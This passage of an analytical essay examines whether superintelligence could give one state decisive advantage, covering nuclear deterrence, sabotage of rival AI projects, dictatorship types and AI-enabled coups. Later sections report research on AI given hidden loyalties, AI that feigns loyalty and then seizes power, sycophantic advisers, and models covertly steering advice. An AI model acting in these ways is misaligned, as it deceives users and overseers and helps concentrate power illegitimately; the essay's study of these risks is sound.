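The objection is much weaker when the leader is a large state. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if its productivity tripled while the rest of the world's stayed the same, it would produce as much as all other countries combined. Aschenbrenner thinks automated factories could raise growth to tens of percent a year. At 30 percent, output would triple in a little over four years. For the United States to gain this lead, other countries would have to be unable to copy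 the factories during that time.

AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* addresses the related view that AI will develop like the Industrial Revolution, with many competitors who trade, steal ideas and form coalitions against the leader. The post argues that one competitor could still dominate under those conditions. One reason, shown in the table above, is that progress can be gradual and shared but still so fast that a few months' delay leaves a rival the equivalent of years behind.

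The ease of copying AI is a stronger reason to expect the balance to survive. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could easily steal American algorithms, or even a finished model, because laboratory security was so poor. Such a theft could erase the American lead overnight. Copying would also make it easier to strengthen allies, because a state can give away its best model and still have it, unlike a tank. The ally would still need enough chips and electricity to run the model.

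### From designs to victories

A better weapon design does not win a war until someone has built the weapon and trained an army to use it. The F-117, the stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad in 1991, first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983. James Fearon, whose model of conquest appeared earlier, stresses this delay in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Even a brilliant plan for drone swarms needs factories, supply chains and thousands of small decisions, many made by people with conflicting interests.

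Robots could remove some of these delays, as Aschenbrenner expects, but someone would have to build them first. A superintelligent hacker might disable an enemy's communications sooner, without any new factory, so a cyberattack may be the most dangerous early use of a lead. Fearon agrees that this ability could greatly help an invader, at least for a time, if only one side had it. If both sides had it, neither could trust its own systems, and both might hesitate to start anything complicated.

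Winning battles may also not be enough to secure control. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controls superintelligence could defeat any opposition. A reader replied that the United States could not establish stable governments in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite overwhelming military superiority. In most wars a state commits only part of its strength, so the outcome depends on how much each side is willing to lose.

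This is a good objection to the idea that a superior army can easily govern a conquered country, but a weaker one to the idea that superintelligence would end the balance of power. A dominant state could bomb its rivals' weapons factories and data centres whenever they tried to catch up, without having to govern their territory. If machines did the fighting, the dominant state would also lose few soldiers, and its public would have less reason to tire of the war.

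### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, whereas China and Russia could destroy American cities with theirs. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even their nuclear deterrents. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage them, and factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

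Fearon thinks that neither a perfect first strike nor a perfect defence is likely. A perfect first strike would have to destroy submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The target could make the attack harder with decoys and isolated computers. It could also choose its launch plans at random and in secret, so that even an AI that understood the target perfectly could not predict them.

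The table shows how hard it is to destroy every weapon in an arsenal. It gives the chance of doing so, assuming that each attack succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | 50 weapons | 200 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 98% |

An attacker with 99 percent reliability would probably leave two of 200 weapons intact. It also could not know beforehand whether its reliability was 99 or 99.9 percent. Small arsenals are easier to destroy, so North Korea would have more to fear than Russia.

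Missile defence has the same difficulty. Aschenbrenner cites the interception of 99 percent of about 300 missiles that Iran fired at Israel in 2024, by Israel and its allies, as evidence of what defences can already do. At that rate three missiles get through, and they could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads.

Fearon treats a first strike and a defence as two separate ways to escape retaliation, but a state could combine them. If a strike destroyed 99 percent of the weapons and defences stopped 99 percent of the rest, only one weapon in 10,000 would get through. Against an arsenal of 200, the attacker would then have a 98 percent chance of escaping unharmed. This calculation assumes that each weapon fails independently, but a single cyberattack that disabled the whole command system would stop them all at once. Fearon replies that such damage would probably be temporary,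 so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

His best answer is that a threatened state could stop relying on missiles. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and a government that feared for its survival might likewise hide small nuclear bombs in its enemy's cities. Neither a first strike on launchers nor a missile shield would stop these bombs. This would preserve deterrence but make accidents and theft much more dangerous.

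On balance, Fearon's argument is more convincing as long as the threatened state has time to adapt. It is weaker if the lead appears so fast that rivals must face new weapons with their old forces.

Even then, nuclear weapons would directly protect only the nine states that have them and any allies they were willing to defend. Fearon compares old-fashioned war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. China would accept a very high risk to prevent an invasion of Beijing, but perhaps not to save a distant partner. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which nuclear deterrence survives, from a "strategic monopoly" over all rivals. A state with subnuclear dominance could impose its will on most of the world's countries, though the other nuclear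 powers' own territory would remain safe.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Hendrycks and his co-authors, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the rival nearing superintelligence. They propose a system of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Each state would refrain from seeking AI dominance because it expected the attempt to fail.

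A state would carry out its threats in stages, beginning with spying and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, and then bombing data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI. To keep small clashes from growing into a war, the proposal includes communication between the rivals, inspections, and data centres built far from cities.

A single capable rival could sabotage a data centre without allies, but it would have to discover the project in time. Suppose the leader needs 12 months to turn superintelligence into weapons that could disarm its rivals, and a rival needs six months to prepare an effective attack. If the rival discovers the project in month four, it can strike in month ten, but if it discovers the project in month eight, it will not be ready until month fourteen, two months after the leader has its weapons.

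#### What rivals could see

Bostrom thought that governments could easily watch large projects but might miss small ones that were secret from the start. The most advanced AI of 2026 needed huge data centres, which satellites can photograph. But the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon, doubts that outside signs would reveal what the chips inside were doing.

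A new method of building AI might leave even less for rival governments to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost far less than its American competitors. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, uses this case to argue that counting chips and data centres is not enough. A government might miss a breakthrough, or it might see a large order of chips meant for ordinary cloud computing, take it as a sign of a race for superintelligence, and attack for no reason. If each side also fears that the other will strike first on weak evidence, both have a reason to strike even earlier.

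*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI also improves in small steps, so there may be no clear moment at which ordinary programming help becomes forbidden research.

#### Whether a delay is enough

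MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Developers who find that someone has corrupted a model can restore an earlier copy. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other, and both kept going more slowly. A state that believes its survival is at stake might accept such delays.

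That counts heavily against MAIM as a deterrent, but less against sabotage as a way to preserve the balance. If the leader is only six months ahead, a six-month delay removes its lead, as long as the saboteur avoids an equal delay to its own project. The players in those war games did not manage that.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the plan by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. This is plausible, but a superpower that wants to attack may not be able to do so effectively. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because rivals can observe both more easily. This would mean giving up some of AI's benefits for longer.

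Fear could cause a war even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might attack while it still could. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) therefore want the United States, whether or not it is ahead, to invest in surviving a rival's advances by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against new weapons. If other nuclear powers did the same, the country ahead in AI would need a larger and longer lead to dominate them, and its rivals would have less reason to strike first.

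## How each kind of dictatorship might use such an advantage

No dictatorship has ever been able to overcome all its rivals combined, so nobody can measure what one would do with that power. Any answer is an inference from political scientists' theories about states that could lose. One approach is to assume that rivals cannot resist, and then ask which reasons for machines, juntas, bosses and strongmen to behave differently would still apply.

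### What remains when defeat is unlikely

Weeks attributes much of the caution of machines to what a leader's colleagues can do to him if he loses a war. A stripped-down version of her comparison of costs and benefits shows how much depends on that fear. A ruler attacks if:

*pG* − *C* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0

Here *p* is the chance of victory, *G* is what the ruler gains from winning, *C* is the cost of fighting and *L* is his own loss from a defeat. Peace counts as zero, so he attacks only if *p* is greater than (*C* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

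Let *G* be 10 and *C* be 3 for every regime. The leader of a machine loses 20 if he is defeated, because his colleagues will probably dismiss him, but a boss loses only 4. All the numbers in this model are illustrative. With these values, the leader of the machine attacks only if his chance of victory is above 77 percent, while a boss attacks if his is above 50 percent.

| Chance of victory | Expected result for a machine's leader | Expected result for a boss |
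|---|---|---|
| 50% | −8 | 0 |
| 70% | −2 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 4 | 5.6 |
| 99% | 6.7 | 6.9 |

When the chance of victory is 70 percent, only the boss attacks, but at 90 percent both do. The gap between them is always 16 times the chance of defeat, so it shrinks toward zero as victory becomes certain. A leader who is cautious only for fear of losing would then have little reason to hold back.

Weeks estimates that a boss had about three times a machine's odds of starting a dispute, but nearly all the states in the data could have been defeated. If a machine's party officials were careful mainly because they feared losing, the ratio is a poor guide to how a state that cannot lose would behave. If they were careful because they saw little point in conquest, more of the difference should remain. *Strongmen and Straw Men* describes civilian officials as more sceptical of force than officers, but either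 motive could explain this, and the statistics do not separate them.

Lowering *G* to 2 changes the result, because even certain victory then leaves both rulers worse off by 1, so neither attacks. Once a ruler no longer has to worry about defeat, his aims matter more than who can punish him.

AI could also lower the cost of fighting. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons reduces casualties and therefore the political cost of waging war. If *C* fell from 3 to 1, a conquest with a gain of 2, which no government would have bothered with before, could become worthwhile for both the boss and the machine. The boss would attack if its chance of winning were above 83 percent, and the machine if its chance were above 95 percent.

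Either ruler would attack a nuclear power only if victory were extremely likely. If retaliation for a failed attack did either ruler 1,000 units of harm, both would need a chance of success above 99 percent to attack for a gain of 10. The boss is usually indifferent to defeat, but he would care about defeat by a nuclear power because it might kill him. The model therefore predicts that the regimes will differ most when a state is stronger than its rivals but could still suffer an ordinary defeat.

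### Expansion without war

A state that nobody can resist may not need to attack. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war has costs, there are settlements both sides prefer to fighting. Goemans's criticism of Weeks rests on this bargaining argument. If *p* is the stronger side's chance of victory, and *c*A and *c*B are the stronger and weaker sides' costs of war as shares of what they are disputing, both gain from any deal that gives the stronger side a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B.

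In his example, two sides must divide $100, but each can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If each is equally likely to win, fighting is worth $30 to each side, so each should accept any offer above $30. The table extends the example to unequal opponents.

| Stronger side's chance of victory | What the stronger side expects from war | Most the weaker side would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 | $70 |
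| 65% | $45 | $85 |
| 80% | $60 | $100 |
| 99% | $79 | $100 |

When the stronger side's chance of winning is 80 percent or more, the weaker side would rather hand over everything than fight. This also suits the stronger side, which gets $100 instead of at most $80 from a war. A boss and a politburo would both have reason to prefer a surrender, unless the ruler wanted the glory of war.

Stalin took Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania without fighting a war. In the autumn of 1939 he demanded military bases in all three countries, and their governments agreed. In June 1940 he demanded new governments and free entry for his troops, and they agreed again. He annexed the three countries that August.

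A dictatorship with a decisive strategic advantage could therefore expand greatly and still have a peaceful record in the usual data. An ultimatum backed by a threat of force can count as a militarized dispute, but the dictatorship doesn't have to make the threat if other governments already know what will happen if they refuse. To judge such a state, researchers would have to record what other states gave up, such as territory, bases, control of their foreign policy, and perhaps their own AI industries.

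#### Why a weaker state might still fight

Fearon gives two main reasons why states fail to find the settlement both would prefer. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it cannot safely reveal. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese could not correct the Russians by explaining their plans, because doing so would have helped Russia defeat them.

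A government with secret weapons designed by superintelligence would have the same trouble. Other states might reject its demands because they did not believe in weapons they had never seen, but describing the weapons might help those states find a defence. Fearon notes that a rising state may seek out a war to prove its strength. A dominant dictatorship might attack one small country to make the rest submit. This could tempt a careful politburo as much as a boss.

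The other reason is that a stronger state may be unable to make a promise others can rely on. The Finns refused Stalin's demands in 1939 partly because they expected him to use any concession to extract more. Fearon argues that a declining state may start a war even if it does not expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

Suppose two states, one of them declining, dispute land that yields $10 billion a year for ten years. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war today, which would cost it $20 billion, so fighting is worth $30 billion to it. If it waits a year, its rival will be unbeatable and can take everything. The rival can offer it all of this year's $10 billion but can't be held to any promise about later years, so the declining state fights now. If the rival's chance of victory would rise only to 55 percent, taking this year's $10 billion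 and waiting would be worth at least $30.5 billion, and the declining state could accept a deal. Powell (2006) likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down.

A war of this kind would come before the advantage was complete. A machine might be better at preventing it, because its promises could be easier to trust. Perry argued that strong parties have rules that make agreements last, and that officials who wanted an agreement kept could remove a leader who broke it. That restraint comes from inside the regime, so it could in principle survive after foreigners could no longer enforce agreements. But it would fail as soon as the officials themselves expected to gain from breaking the agreement.

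Some governments would resist even without hope of winning. Fearon suggests that the Finns and the Chechens fought much stronger opponents partly to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. This makes much less sense against an enemy that loses only machines than against one that minds losing soldiers. A ruler who expects the conqueror to kill him may also refuse terms that his country would be better off accepting, for the reason Debs and Goemans gave about leaders who fear losing office.

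### What rulers and their colleagues want

Regimes of the same type can have different aims. Mexico under the PRI and North Vietnam under Le Duan were both machines, but the PRI wanted no foreign territory, while Le Duan's party wanted South Vietnam enough to fight a long war for it. A weapon that made victory easy and certain would have changed little for the PRI but would have removed North Vietnam's main reason for delay.

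The party regimes likely to build superintelligence are different from the ones that produced the peaceful record. Weisiger found that this record came mainly from non-communist regimes. Among party regimes, only China is near the front of AI research, and its leaders describe its territorial claim on Taiwan as essential.

Party officials who share in the gains of conquest may also lose their reason to object to it. In the earlier illustration of Snyder's theory, a committee that bore half the country's costs rejected projects that cost 30 and brought in 10. If AI reduced the cost of each project to 5, the committee would pay 2.5 for a gain of 10 and approve them all. The rulers in Lake's theory, who keep the revenue from conquered people, would behave the same way.

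AI could also make conquest less rewarding. A state whose automated factories produce nearly everything it wants has little use for a neighbour's workers, and Gartzke made a similar argument about economies based on skills and capital. But such a state might still want minerals, or land for power stations and data centres. Every kind of regime, including a democracy, would also want to stop other states from building their own superintelligence.

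#### Officers

Officers may feel that motive most strongly. Weeks expects them to worry about what an enemy will do if nobody stops it, so they may value peace at less than zero. An officer who values peace at −3 will favour a war that is sure to leave him at −1, which the leader of a machine and a boss would both refuse. On this reasoning, a junta could be more aggressive than either when there is little to gain.

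The evidence for that prediction is weak. Kim found that juntas were no more aggressive than machines once he gave each pair of states its own baseline. An officer would also have less to fear from waiting if he knew that no neighbour could ever catch up, though the fear would remain if he thought the advantage might be temporary.

#### One man or a committee

A boss can act on an ambition that most of his colleagues would reject. How well a committee prevents this depends on how common the ambition is and whether a majority is enough to act. The table shows the chance that the leadership approves the conquest of a helpless neighbour under each arrangement, assuming that the members of a seven-man politburo form their views independently.

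| Share of senior politicians who want the conquest | One ruler decides | Four of seven must agree | All seven must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 3% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 97% | 21% |

If few politicians want the conquest, a majority vote nearly always prevents it. But if most of them want it, a vote makes it more likely than leaving the decision to one man chosen at random would. Only a veto for each member makes conquest less likely in every row of the table.

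Real politburos rarely work like that. Mikoyan objected to putting missiles in Cuba but could not stop it. Members also influence each other, and leaders promote people who agree with them, so a committee of seven may hold only two or three independent opinions. But men who fight their way to unchecked power are probably more ambitious than the average politician, so a boss may be much more likely than his colleagues to want the conquest.

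This advantage of committees does not depend on foreign resistance, so it is the best reason to expect that a machine would still be safer than a boss. It applies only if most of the officials are content with what the country already has, and nobody has measured that across regimes.

#### Ruling the conquered

After winning the war, the conqueror would still have to control the territory. Revolts brought down the First Emperor's dynasty when it had no foreign rival left, and insurgents wore down the American occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan. If *C* includes years of occupation, many conquests would still be unprofitable even if victory were certain.

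A machine might feel this cost more than a boss. Its officials' careers depend on a working economy, and a large occupation would give more power to the army and the security services, which party leaders usually want to keep under control. A boss could plunder a province and ignore its decline.

These differences would shrink if AI did the policing. Cheap surveillance could find rebels early, and robots would replace workers who went on strike. A dominant state could also avoid ruling other countries directly by leaving their governments in place and dictating their policies, much as Moscow did in Eastern Europe. It would then need very few of its own people abroad.

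### When AI replaces the people who can refuse

So far we have assumed that the type of regime stays the same. But AI able to defeat every foreign rival could probably also do the work of the officers and officials a ruler depends on at home. A machine regime that built such AI might therefore become a different type of regime.

Every dictator so far has needed other people. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, explains that a ruler needs soldiers to defeat a mass uprising, but those soldiers can also overthrow him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators have also needed a coalition of supporters to run the state, but would no longer need one if AI that obeyed them could perform the state's main functions.

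*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three ways AI could help one person or a small group seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to him. Someone who builds AI could give it a hidden loyalty, which it would pass on to later systems it helped design. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, break into military computers or secretly build weapons.

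Automating part of an army could be enough for a coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that some used only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Once in power, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies, who today could remove him in turn.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, said in a 2026 interview with Gultasli (*Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*) that AI could be programmed for "complete obedience". This would remove a restraint on rulers, because today a soldier can refuse an illegal order, and officials who doubt an instruction can question it or carry it out slowly.

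#### From machine to boss

Khrushchev's fall in 1964 shows what this would mean for a party regime. The plotters needed the KGB's cooperation as well as votes. If AI loyal to Khrushchev had run the security service, it could have reported the plot to him and arrested the plotters. The party's rules would have been the same, but his colleagues could not have enforced their vote. By Weeks's definition, the Soviet Union would have become a boss regime.

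In the model, the leader's loss from defeat then falls from 20 to 4, and he attacks once his chance of victory reaches 50 percent, rather than 77 percent. This would matter most before the country's advantage was complete, when its rivals could still fight back and a war could go badly. A country's regime type when it begins to build superintelligence may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour a few years later. That applies to democracies too, and Forethought warns that a coup in the leading country could give the plotters control over the rest of the world.

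Some motives for war would weaken. A boss who cannot be overthrown does not need a foreign war to keep a restless army busy, as McKoy thinks Saddam did, and he can accept a poor settlement without expecting his generals to kill him. Debs and Goemans would expect such a ruler to fight fewer desperate wars. Valenzuela Correa and Smith would expect him to start conflicts for personal reasons, because no failure could remove him from power. It is not known which effect would be larger, but desperate wars come mostly from weakness, and a ruler with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to be desperate in any case.

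#### Whether a ruler could trust his machines

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run because machines have none of the feelings that tie people to a ruler and cannot be punished. AI may also develop in ways that nobody can predict or control, while workers who lose their jobs to it become a large and angry population.

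A dictator keeps his generals loyal by rewarding some and executing others, and neither method works on software. But if training can make AI loyal, he would not need rewards or threats. If the training fails, he may lose power, though not necessarily to anyone who would restrain the state. Forethought thinks a coup that relied on AI only pretending to be loyal might succeed for a time before the AI took power for itself.

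A ruler would also depend on whoever builds and maintains his AI. If the AI were secretly loyal to its chief engineer, that engineer would be as dangerous to the ruler as the commander of the palace guard used to be. The ruler would then have to control a much smaller group than his armed men, but most of them would be hard to check because he could not understand their work.

#### Safeguards in a dictatorship

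Forethought recommends three kinds of safeguard. Developers and governments should set rules for AI, such as requiring it to obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties. They should enforce these rules with technical measures, including independent audits, monitoring, and computer security that even senior executives cannot get around. They should also spread control by sharing powerful AI with several institutions, buying military AI from more than one supplier, and making sure no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup.

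Forethought designed these measures for democracies, and some of them would achieve little elsewhere. AI that obeys the law gives little protection if the leader can change the law, as Xi did when he abolished presidential term limits. Legislators and outside auditors also cannot do much if they owe their jobs to the leader they are supposed to oversee.

Shared command of military AI is more promising, at least in a machine regime. Forethought argues that even powerful people have reason to support safeguards while nobody knows who will be able to seize power. Senior party officials are in that position. Each could lose everything if another gained sole control, so they might require several officials to sign any large order and put different AI systems under different offices. A boss lacks this reason to support safeguards because he already knows that he would benefit from sole control.

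The officials would have to act early, before the leader became too powerful to refuse. Forethought warns that a war or another crisis could lead governments to rush military AI into use without sufficient safeguards, and a race for superintelligence could create similar pressure for years. Even a leader with no plan to seize power might demand sole command because it would be faster.

### Whether AI would correct a ruler or flatter him

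Putin's planners underestimated Ukrainian resistance, and few of the people around him dared to object. An AI adviser, with no family or career to protect, could compare the plan with every survey and intelligence report and give the ruler an estimate that his generals were afraid to give.

An AI adviser might also solve the problem in Egorov and Sonin's model, in which a frightened ruler prefers mediocre advisers because competent ones can tell when betraying him would benefit them. A rival cannot bribe software with money or a ministry, so a ruler who trusted his AI could have both competence and loyalty. If he suspected that it was secretly loyal to someone else, he would again have to choose between the two.

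Other writers expect AI to make a dictator's information worse. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI makes dictators more dangerous by distorting their decisions. They wrote that it can undermine autocracies by reinforcing "their own ideologies and fantasies" at the expense of a better understanding of the world (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

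*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI advisers to the ministers of Chinese emperors. After the First Emperor's death, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. When the new emperor asked his officials what it was, some said nothing, some agreed with Zhao, and some said it was a deer. Zhao later prosecuted those who had called it a deer. After that, nobody dared to contradict Zhao, and the emperor had no way to learn the truth.

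Niu sees a parallel in the way developers train AI on human approval, which can teach it to give answers that people like. The parallel is imperfect because Zhao frightened the officials to serve his own ambition, while a flattering chatbot has only learned what its users reward. Niu's other example, the palace eunuchs who carried urgent documents for later emperors, fits better. The eunuchs gained power by deciding which reports the emperor saw first. A ruler who reads only summaries written by AI depends in the same way on whatever determines what goes into them.

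#### What experiments with ordinary users show

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who received flattering answers from AI became more convinced that they were in the right. They also trusted the AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to consult it again.

A larger experiment had a more encouraging result. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people choices drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with AI. The AI offered 63 percent more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. Even so, among people who began with opposite inclinations, those who talked to the AI ended up closer together than those who didn't. Their accuracy also improved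 slightly on questions with a correct answer.

The result surprised specialists, 82 percent of whom had expected the AI to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned something from the arguments and discounted the flattery. When the researchers told the AI to flatter more, it brought people together less, but still left them no further apart than having no AI.

Unlike these participants, a boss can choose who builds his AI adviser and punish its makers, which probably makes flattery more dangerous. Engineers who fear him may adjust the AI until it agrees with him, just as Russia's spies exaggerated their success in Ukraine. The AI would also work from reports written by frightened officials. In a machine, several politburo members could each consult a different AI and compare the answers, making a single flattering system easier to notice.

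AI advice can also mislead a ruler without flattering him. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer their advice toward their own opinions. A ruler who had learned to discount praise might still miss such steering, and whoever shaped the AI's opinions would gain influence over his decisions.

Bad advice matters less as the advantage grows. A ruler with a 99 percent chance of victory is no worse off if his AI tells him it is 100. The error matters more if his real chance is 40 percent and the AI estimates 70. With the values used earlier, a boss who trusts that estimate would attack, though accurate advice would have kept him at peace. The leader of a machine who trusts it would still hold back, because he needs a 77 percent chance. His fear of his colleagues makes him require better odds, which leaves room for error, but he would lose that margin if the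 same AI had also made his colleagues powerless.
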